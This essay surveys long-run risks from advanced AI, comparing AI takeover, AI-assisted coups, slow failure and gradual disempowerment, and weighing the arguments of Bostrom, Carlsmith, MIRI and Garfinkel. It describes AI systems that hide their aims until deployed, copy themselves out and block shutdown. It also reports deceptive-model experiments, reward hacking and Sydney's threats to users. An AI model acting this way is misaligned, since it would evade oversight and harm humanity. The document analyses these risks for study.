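# Long-run risks from advanced AI other than accidents, and how they bear on concern about accidents

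## Accidents, misuse and gradual change: the kinds of long-run risk

Long-run risks from advanced AI are ways it could make the future permanently worse. The best known is that an AI system with goals nobody intended could take control away from people, but others involve no such takeover. Two hypothetical cases show the range.

In one scenario, a company trains an AI system to run its research. The system has learned a goal its makers didn't intend, and it behaves well while it needs them. Within a few days, it copies itself to machines outside the company, seizes the communications and weapons it needs, and blocks every attempt to switch it off.

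In the other scenario, a hundred years pass in which every AI system does what its owner asks. Firms hand their work, and then their decisions, to AI because their rivals do. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and need little from their citizens. By the end, people may still be comfortable, but nothing they buy, vote for or refuse to do affects where society goes.

The research system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. An *aligned* system pursues the aims they did intend, which may be bad ones. *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining control over humanity against human wishes. The hundred-year case is an example of *gradual disempowerment*, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this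 idea at length, but uses "alignment" more loosely, for how far any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. In that sense, an economy can be misaligned even if every AI in it is aligned in the narrow sense. The narrow sense is the one that matters for sorting the risks, so "misaligned" on its own will refer to AI systems.

### Catastrophe without extinction

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys nearly all of the future's potential value. Extinction is the plainest form, but the standard definitions have always been wider. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), covers both the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". For AI, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie,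 2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. It separates these from harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery. Europe, for example, recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people.

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". On that wording, the hundred-year case might not qualify, however it ended. Kulveit and colleagues do count it, because the loss would be permanent. Their usage seems better, since a permanent end state is no less bad for taking a century to arrive.

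It is harder to say how much value such a world would lose. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment in which people stay rich while almost all economic activity serves ends unrelated to them, and they call this an enormous loss of human potential. In their "absolute" version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet basic needs, which is much closer to extinction. Whether the relative version destroys *nearly all* of the future's value depends on what the AI-run economy does with its resources and whether any of that is worth having. That is partly a question about values, so more evidence about AI will not settle it.

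### Sorting by cause and sorting by lasting effect

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* in 2019, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into two kinds. *Misuse risk* is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do great harm or to seize power. *Accident risk* is the risk that an AI system causes great harm its makers and users did not intend. The standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads the road, but in discussions of the long-run future the term mainly means a misaligned system taking control.

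Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the categories of accident and misuse missed a great deal. They added a third, now known as *structural risk*, in which AI changes incentives and institutions so that harm follows without anyone's error or malice. They illustrate it with the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war and widen it. For AI, they imagine better sensors and data processing that let one state track another's missile submarines. A state that fears losing its deterrent then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve any AI. They also count the displacement of labour among AI's structural effects.

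The division rests on counterfactuals. Misuse might have been avoided if a malicious person had lacked the motive or the access, and an accident if an engineer had been more careful. Changing any one agent's behaviour, however, would do little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off.

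Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since built that test into a definition. Their 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, calls a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) They also divide accidents into *misalignment* and *mistakes*. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, with "knowingly" defined very broadly to include biases learned during training. In a mistake, the system does not know that it will cause harm, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. They stress that their four risk areas overlap and do not cover everything. They leave structural risks out of their technical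 plan, largely because these often call for new norms or institutions that no developer can create alone.

A year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, had cut the field differently. His 2018 talk was addressed to effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and he wanted to know which concerns about AI could move someone who cares chiefly about the far future. He discussed three:

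- *Instability*: AI raises the risk of a permanently damaging conflict or collapse, such as a war between great powers.
- *Lock-in*: a decision about how people design or govern AI fixes some feature of the world for an extremely long time.
- *Accidents*: AI systems prove hard to use safely, and a failure does lasting harm.

He had doubts about each. A mid-sized war may leave little trace over the very long run, an example of *washing out*, in which an action's effects fade until they make no predictable difference to the far future. Lock-in has few clear precedents beyond the major religions, and it is hard to judge in advance what would be good to lock in. He found the published arguments about accidents far from decisive. In every case he was looking for *leverage*, the chance to change a long-run outcome in a foreseeable direction, and even a technology that transforms the world can offer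 very little of it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks by how the harm comes about, while Garfinkel mostly asks how it would last. The categories in the two schemes don't correspond one to one. A war that AI makes more likely is structural in cause and a case of instability in effect. An AI takeover would start as an accident and end as a lock-in. *Value drift* is change over time, chosen by no one, in the values that guide a society or its successors. It is structural in cause but has no obvious place in Garfinkel's scheme. It is the opposite of lock-in while it continues, though the values that a society drifts into may later lock in.

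### Two questions inside the word "accident"

In ordinary speech, "accident" suggests both that the machine did something nobody wanted and that it happened all at once, but either can be true without the other. Kasirzadeh distinguishes risks by pace and causal path: *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt large-scale event ruins humanity's prospects, and *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller disruptions wear society down until some trigger makes it collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses six dimensions, and classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. Two dimensions are enough here: whether the AI is misaligned, and whether the harm is sudden.

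| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is misaligned** | AI takeover | Slow failure of systems that optimise the wrong measures |
| **The AI does what its owner or user asks** | AI-assisted coup | Gradual disempowerment |

The coup belongs in the aligned row because the AI's obedience makes it possible. Someone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Shah and colleagues note that as AI automates more real-world actions, a bad actor depends less on help from other people. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase it. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, which would exclude a coup led by the head of the company that built the system.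 The broader definition given earlier includes it.

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, describes slow failure. Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and much worse at what those measures stand for, such as less crime. An automated police force that pursues fewer complaints and a stronger public sense of security will at first deliver something close to real safety. Later it scores better on those measures by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People repair the measures for a while, until the repairs become too complex for human reasoning and they hand that work to machines as well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The essay also describes a sudden version, in which systems that seek influence behave well until some shock and then fail together. Christiano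 says there is no sharp distinction between a measure that has broken down and a system that was never pursuing that measure.

*Non-accident risk* covers every cell of the table except AI takeover. The coup and gradual disempowerment are non-accident risks on almost any definition. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that their gradual disempowerment scenario needs no coordinated power-seeking by AI, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

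People disagree about how to classify slow failure, although both of the following descriptions fit it. Christiano presents it as what happens if people fail at "intent alignment" (roughly, getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want), which puts it in the same category as takeover. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, classes it as neither accident nor misuse, since competent people without ill will hand over control to stay competitive.

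The disagreement matters because people doubt the accident argument for different reasons. People who expect AI systems to turn out aligned have reason to dismiss both slow failure and takeover. But doubting only that one system will leap far ahead of everything else is no reason to dismiss slow failure, since Christiano's story does not depend on such a leap.

The columns overlap as well. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path builds slowly but ends in a triggering event and a collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance and social conflict, which could slow the process, reverse it or turn it into a sudden break, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. If he is right, purely gradual cases will be rarer than the table implies. The rows would still be distinct, since a violent public reaction to AI does not require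 a misaligned machine.

People disagree about whether an accident can be someone's fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person whom it had detected in time to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* objected to describing this simply as an accident. A legal scale came up in the discussion there, running from intent, through known side effects, recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance one should have known about), to accidents proper, which nobody could have expected. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, understood the word more broadly, noting that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for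 them. "Accident risk" is best taken in Shah's sense, so that it includes a takeover by a system whose developer had ignored warnings. That would be reckless in law, but nobody would have intended the harm.

### Substitution and offset

Garfinkel asked his audience whether the reasons that first drew them to AI still held and, if not, whether other reasons could replace them. His question invites *substitution*, which means using non-accident risks to justify concern about AI when the accident argument is doubted. Suppose a family has set aside money for an old house because a surveyor warned that the wiring could start a fire. An electrician then finds the wiring sound, but the walls are damp. The family has to decide whether the damp alone justifies spending the money on the house rather than using it for anything else.

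*Offset* is the reduction in the value of preventing accidents that follows from taking non-accident risks seriously. Suppose a house has dangerous wiring and the sea is wearing away the cliff under it. The house may stand for only ten more years, so rewiring it is worth less than it would be if the house were on firm ground.

A little arithmetic makes offset exact. Let *a* be the chance that an AI accident ruins the future this century, and *q* the chance that, if no accident does, some other existential catastrophe does. Let *F*, for Flourishing, be the expected value of the future if it escapes both, as a share of the best feasible. The probability of escaping both is *S*, for Surviving, and equals (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). If a ruined future is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is

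(1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*F*.

Cutting *a* by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01 × (1 − *q*) × *F*. Someone who raises their estimate of *q* from zero to 20% should value that cut a fifth less. If value drift would halve *F*, the worth of a future that suffers no catastrophe, it would also halve the worth of preventing accidents. This calculation assumes that work to prevent accidents does not affect *q* or *F*, which may well be false.

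The answer about substitution does not settle the answer about offset. For substitution, it matters whether anyone can reduce the risk. Offset depends only on how much the risk will destroy, whether or not anyone can prevent it. Treating the damp may be a good use of the family's money, even though the damp barely changes the value of rewiring. If nobody can shore up the cliff, it gives the family no reason to spend money on the house, and it greatly reduces the value of rewiring.

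The same goes for AI. A 2% risk of a coup could be an excellent reason to work on AI if an easy legal reform would remove it, even though the risk lowers the value of preventing accidents by only 2%. A 50% risk of gradual disempowerment would halve that value even if nobody could slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues, who take that risk as seriously as anyone, write that no one yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

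## The view that catastrophic accidents matter most

People who rank accidents above every other danger from AI are nearly always thinking of takeover by a misaligned system. They expect companies to build systems that could overpower humanity, doubt that anyone knows how to give such systems the right goals, and think that nobody would be able to try again after a failure. Different writers argue for this conclusion in different ways, so an objection that refutes one argument may not refute another.

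### Bostrom's version: one system leaps ahead

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Bostrom starts with how quickly an AI might become one, and treats the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first people supply the effort. Once the system can do much of the research on itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Unless recalcitrance rises just as fast, the system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or less.

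Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals when its AI reaches human level. If going from there to superintelligence takes ten years, the rivals have time to catch up, but if it takes a week, the first system finishes before any other has started. Bostrom calls the result a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to take complete control of the world.

What happens next depends on the system's goal, and Bostrom sees no reason to expect a kind goal just because the system is intelligent. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with many different final goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini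 give the example of a system built to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing, so even this harmless-sounding goal gives it a reason to get money.

The usual illustration is a factory owner who tells a superintelligence to maximise paperclip production. It works out that it can make the most paperclips by taking over all the world's resources. The owner also wanted a habitable planet, but asked only for paperclips.

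The last step in the argument is that nobody would catch the problem in time. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because good behaviour gets it deployed. Tests would then be reassuring until the system no longer needed anyone's approval.

Philosophers have attacked the orthogonality thesis in particular. Bales and colleagues report an objection by Müller and Cannon, who accept the thesis if intelligence means only skill at finding means to ends. They argue that a system dangerous to humanity would need a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and that this reflection would push it towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many capable people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without undergoing such a change. That seems right, and it is enough to show that the danger remains possible, though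 not how likely it is.

### Carlsmith's version: no leap required

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) partly to update the argument to fit machine learning. He puts much less weight than earlier writers did on very rapid escalation, AI that improves itself, or one actor coming to dominate the world.

His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Here, a system "seeks power" if its plans include getting or keeping the means to affect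 the world, even if it has nothing like ambition.

Carlsmith gives six premises about the period up to 2070 and assigns each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% |
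| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith called the figure highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Changing the third premise alone from 40% to 80% would double the estimate. Long chains of premises are also known to produce estimates that are too low when people are overly cautious about each step. Someone who assigns 80% to each of six claims ends up at 26%, even if every claim deserved to be near certain. An estimate can also be too high if someone runs through the steps without asking how each might fail. Carlsmith also notes that his figure covers only this one route to catastrophe.

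The fifth premise concerns the combined power-seeking of many systems, so it doesn't require any single one to conquer the world. Bales and colleagues describe two ways AI could gain power without being far smarter than people. Software is easy to copy, so many capable systems could appear quickly and, if they cooperated, take control through their numbers. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as when a military gives AI control of its drones.

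Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because it makes an accident much harder to contain. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but a power-seeking AI would also actively work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with more skill than they have. An AI that causes harm without seeking power can do only as much damage as its existing powers allow, and it won't try to keep those powers if people try to take them away. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how harm from such an AI would reach an existential scale before anyone corrected the problem.

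He is cautious about the popular comparison with other species, which holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: one chance, and no method

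Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far more pessimistic. Soares explained their case in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Why building superintelligence means human extinction with Nate Soares*. He describes present systems as "grown not crafted" and compares alignment with computer security, where an attacker may need only one hole that the defenders missed. He calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

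Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a fuller statement of the reasoning, *The Problem*, in early 2025. It begins from the claim that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as behaving in a goal-directed way. A system that can finish a large engineering project in an unpredictable world has to keep returning to its goal whenever it meets an obstacle. People who try to change that goal or switch the system off are also such obstacles.

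The next claim is that such systems will probably have the wrong goals. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served this purpose until people invented junk food.

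The comparison with evolution helps explain the worry but can't settle whether it is justified. Developers can, to some extent, plan ahead, inspect a network and choose its training data to produce a particular result, none of which evolution could do. MIRI replies that they can do very little of this, because researchers who study the inside of neural networks admit that they understand them poorly, and penalising suspicious reasoning in training may only make it harder to detect.

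Finally, engineers normally learn from failure, but MIRI thinks they won't be able to do this with superintelligence, because many of the relevant problems don't appear in weaker systems. Developers must therefore solve them on the first attempt that matters. Testing weaker systems would be like trying to find out whether someone would abuse power in real life by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

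MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively and soon. They disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how hard it is to avoid building power-seeking systems and whether people could contain the ones that go wrong, rather than about whether powerful AI will arrive. Even if his first two premises were certain, his 2021 figures for the other four would multiply to only about 10%. Those four would have to average about 97% to reach 90%.

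### Why put accidents first?

Someone could accept all this and still rank a coup or the gradual loss of human influence above accidents. One reason for putting accidents first is timing. In 2025 MIRI was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Gradual disempowerment could take much longer. But a coup might come sooner than an AI takeover, because automated surveillance, censorship and policing may all require less capable AI than defeating humanity does. Timing is therefore a stronger reason to rank accidents above gradual disempowerment than to rank them above coups.

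Timing also matters less than it may seem, because the value of the future, (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*F*, depends on the size of the dangers and not on their order. Suppose *q*, the chance of some other existential catastrophe if no accident occurs, is 20%. Cutting the accident risk *a* by one percentage point then adds 0.008*F*. If *a* is 90%, roughly MIRI's view, cutting *q* by a point adds only 0.001*F*, an eighth as much, because the world will probably not last long enough to benefit. If *a* is 5%, cutting *q* by a point adds 0.0095*F*, slightly more than the same cut in *a*. So a pessimist about accidents has good reason to put them first, but someone with Carlsmith's original estimate needs a further reason, such as a belief that accidents are easier to prevent. An early danger is still more urgent, since people can postpone work on a later one until they know more.

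Another reason to rank catastrophic accidents first is that their effects may be more permanent. A superintelligence that had taken control would presumably keep it, whereas human rulers die and institutions change. Some people add that only extinction reliably lasts, or that an aligned AI would itself deal with the remaining risks. Both claims would strengthen the case for this ranking, but each needs its own argument.

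The most distinctive reason is that, according to MIRI, nobody is in a position to control a superintelligence. MIRI's Malo Bourgon said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superintelligence would in principle probably give someone a decisive advantage over everyone else. Some people fear that a dictator or a company will gain this advantage, but MIRI thinks developers are very far from being able to choose a superintelligence's goal. On this view, even the old warning to be careful what you wish for is too optimistic, because it assumes that developers would get a wish at all.

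An advanced AI that followed orders literally could obey a president's order to keep them in office for life by keeping them alive in a coma. To prevent this, the president would need a system that fills in everything the order left out as they would have wanted, which is very close to the problem MIRI thinks nobody can solve. If MIRI is right, it matters little who owns the system, because its owner will lose control along with everyone else.

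This argument is good for superintelligence but poor for anything weaker. A government can track its opponents with software that works tolerably well, even if the software doesn't follow its wishes perfectly. The argument also depends on alignment being very hard. Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise left a 60% chance that safe systems would not be much harder to build than dangerous ones. In that case the owner might well get an obedient system, and what the owner wanted would matter a great deal. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an introductory answer on the forum LessWrong, takes a broader view than MIRI. It says that for advanced AI to go well, people have to both stop bad actors from misusing it and solve alignment.

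### Garfinkel's objections, and how they have aged

In 2018, Garfinkel found the published case for concern about accidents far from decisive. At the time, that case consisted largely of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. He objected that it relied on vague concepts, toy examples and leaps in ability that nobody had shown to be likely, and that it overlooked the ability of machine learning systems to pick up subtle behaviour. He discussed the argument at greater length in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

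He had in mind vague concepts such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals". Later writers have partly met this complaint. Carlsmith avoids describing an AI as a maximiser of some function and specifies what the systems he discusses can do. Bales and colleagues suggest replacing "superintelligence" with "supercapability", since the argument requires only that a system be very good at things that bring power.

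The meaning of "goal" is still unclear. MIRI's example of goal-directed behaviour is Stockfish, a chess program that plays relentlessly to win and changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes. Yet Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone closing the program, because it models only the chessboard. Relentlessness is therefore not enough to make a system dangerous. The system would also need something like Carlsmith's strategic awareness, and aims that extend beyond the task in front of it. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Bales and colleagues cite, argues that people can build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Companies may not choose to, however, because a machine that can pursue a long project unaided is so useful.

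Researchers now have real examples of training producing something other than what the designers had in mind, though the early ones were small. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but was rewarded for points. It steered in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. In another experiment, an AI learned to collect shields because they protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. Neither example involved a machine trying to gain power over anyone.

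Experiments on deception come closer. MIRI points to the "Sleeper Agents" work of January 2024, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned (incompetently) about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. Because the researchers had planted the instructions, this is evidence that a model can conceal an aim, but not that ordinary training will give it one worth concealing. MIRI reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, had similar findings with OpenAI's o1-preview model later that year. Garfinkel could no longer say that the case rests on thought experiments about paperclips, but these experiments are still far from showing a takeover, and the argument that one could follow still depends on theory.

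Garfinkel's doubts about leaps have held up better as a criticism of Bostrom than as a criticism of the accident argument in general. In the 2020 interview he discussed the "brain in a box" picture, in which one system with general human-level ability appears in a world that otherwise has little advanced AI. AI has not developed that way. It has improved very quickly, but many systems have improved together, and several companies have stayed close to one another in the lead. MIRI's example of a leap is Go, where AI went in about a year from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best. Unlike the work of a laboratory or an army, Go has fixed rules, gives an instant and unambiguous score, and lets a program play itself millions of times.

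A gradual increase in AI capabilities should help, because less capable systems would fail first and do less damage, and people could learn from those failures. One commenter on *The problem*, the version of MIRI's essay on LessWrong, thought that three years of working with near-human AI would make takeover look about a third as likely. MIRI expects such a period to help much less, because the first systems to attempt deception will be bad at it, so observers may conclude that deception isn't a serious threat, and fixing visible behaviour may leave the underlying goal unchanged. Both effects are plausible. How much early failures help depends on whether developers find out *why* a system misbehaved or only train it until the misbehaviour stops.

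Garfinkel was most clearly right about subtle behaviour. Earlier writers had stressed how hard it would be to spell out everything people care about. He replied that machine learning systems already did things nobody could specify precisely, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters. He also noted that researchers shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow, whereas in the paperclip story they finish building the mind and then give it a goal. Chatbots have since supported his argument, because they usually understand loosely worded requests, including much that the user left unsaid. If a chatbot did cover the planet in paperclips, it would not be because it had misunderstood the factory owner.

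MIRI therefore now emphasizes whether a system *pursues* what people want, and points out that an AI can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values. It cites Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for threatening users, as a glimpse of what training had hidden. This worry is more serious than the old one and harder to test, because a system that shares its developers' aims will usually give the same answers as one that merely imitates them.

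MIRI tries to fill the gap by counting possible goals. *The problem* (2025) argues that most possible goals for a superintelligence would be very bad for us, so not knowing its goal is no reason for optimism. Garfinkel had already objected to this reasoning in 2020. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but you can't infer much from that about a novelist's next sentence, because novelists don't pick letters at random, and developers don't pick goals at random either. Bales and colleagues likewise recommend paying attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have. MIRI can reasonably reply that training may select for good *behaviour* without determining the goal behind it, but then its case depends on how training works, and the count of possible goals adds little.

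Expert opinion has also shifted. Garfinkel took seriously the fact that many AI researchers, perhaps most, found these worries implausible when they encountered a summary of them. Since then Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the field's three most cited living scientists, have signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That makes it much harder to dismiss this as an outsiders' concern. It doesn't show that accidents matter most, because the statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. The signatories also lack precise estimates. MIRI quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance within twenty years on one occasion and more than 50%, with no date, on another.

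In 2018 Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He thought this should make people suspicious of their own motives. Carlsmith mostly rejects the charge. He thinks the core concern was always that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and that, with the wrong objectives, they might have reason to disempower people. That concern has survived. But in Bostrom's version the leap also explained why nobody could learn from smaller failures first. People who no longer expect the leap have to explain in some other way why developers would miss or ignore the warnings, and they now rely on competition between companies and on systems that hide their faults.

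## The view that people could lose influence gradually

Competition between companies could also cause people to lose influence gradually, even if no AI system hides its faults or turns on its owner. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions can't run without people. Employers need workers, armies need soldiers, ministries need officials and films need audiences, so anyone who wants to run a country or a business has to keep many people alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate.

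AI could end society's need for human participation. People's explicit control would then weaken too, because much of its force depends on that need. For example, a strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much being needed protects them, because every society so far has needed people.

### How people could stop being necessary

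Firms pay people to work, and people spend their wages on what firms make. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. A commuter can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the commuter earns wages too. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and firms have less reason to make what workers used to buy.

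Earlier machines left people something else to do. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. AI might do both, and the argument depends on it eventually working out what needs doing, as well as doing it, in most kinds of work.

Firms would have good reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing, whereas every new accountant takes years to train. They owe an AI no minimum wage and pay no social security contributions for it. Expectations could also speed up automation. If students think AI will be doing accountancy by the time they qualify, fewer will study it, and firms will have fewer accountants to hire. Firms would also hand over decisions, such as whom to employ and where to invest, because a manager who checks each one will be slower than a rival who doesn't.

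Kulveit and colleagues apply an idea from the study of evolution to culture. Beliefs and practices need people to spread them, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This safeguard is weak, since societies have kept up terrible ideologies for generations, but it sets some limit on how harmful a lasting belief can be. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves could remove that limit, because an ideology would no longer need healthy human followers to survive. AI systems could also try new versions of an idea much faster than people learn to resist them.

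A proposed early example of culture carried by machines is Sydney, the hostile Bing persona. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, would then adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, so Sydney is at best a hint of what such a culture would be like.

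The milder outcome might be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

Governments depend on people for money, force and administration. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up and obey, and officers sometimes refuse. AI could collect revenue, watch the streets and apply the law without human staff. Governments would have reasons to use it, since it would cost less than a civil service, it wouldn't form factions, and rival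 states would be using it too.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

The losses become more serious when they combine. Suppose a democratic country gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages and purchases. Over twenty years, AI comes to do most of the work. Parliament sensibly taxes the half-dozen companies that run the AI and uses the money to pay every citizen a generous income. Most people are richer than before.

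But the government's interests have changed. It used to earn back some of what it spent on schools and hospitals, because educated, healthy people paid more tax. That spending now wins votes but brings in no money, and AI companies supply most of the budget. If a minister refuses their request to automate the courts, they may move to a neighbouring country.

Some citizens object. Few of them have jobs, so few can strike, and they pay too little tax for a tax revolt to put much pressure on the government. Much of what they read comes from AI systems whose owners have a stake in the outcome. The government now pays their income, which gives it new power over them. If they march, automated surveillance helps the police break up the protest early, and few human officers are there to refuse the order.

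People can still vote, and this is where their loss of influence would be easiest to stop. For the loss to be complete, elections have to stop or no longer matter. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and interpret existing ones, so changing the party in power changes little. A later government that wanted to restrict voting would also find it easier than past governments did, because it would no longer need the cooperation of the people it excluded.

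The closest real cases are *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison may understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers. It may also overstate the danger, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it also kept taxing its citizens' work.

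The trouble in this example began with paying everyone an income, which protected people from the labour market by making them depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect other remedies to shift problems from one part of society to another in the same way. If a government regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they hear. If voters get more direct control over the government, its decisions depend more heavily on a culture that AI may already have distorted.

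The general claim is that the economy, culture and the state influence one another in ways that can spread harm as easily as correct it. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. But governments eventually regulated tobacco, so the argument needs a further reason to think that this influence would usually spread harm rather than correct it.

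### Two earlier versions

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a similar slow decline, driven by AI that pursues what people can measure instead of what they care about. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not to help them work out whether that candidate would create the kind of society they want. In this scenario, companies pursuing profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and a state that tries to slow the process falls behind economically and militarily. Everyone gets richer for a while, which makes the decline harder to recognise.

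Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) puts more weight on competition. In his main story, companies buy software to help managers make profitable decisions, and the software gradually replaces the managers. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Eventually the companies no longer need to please people. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

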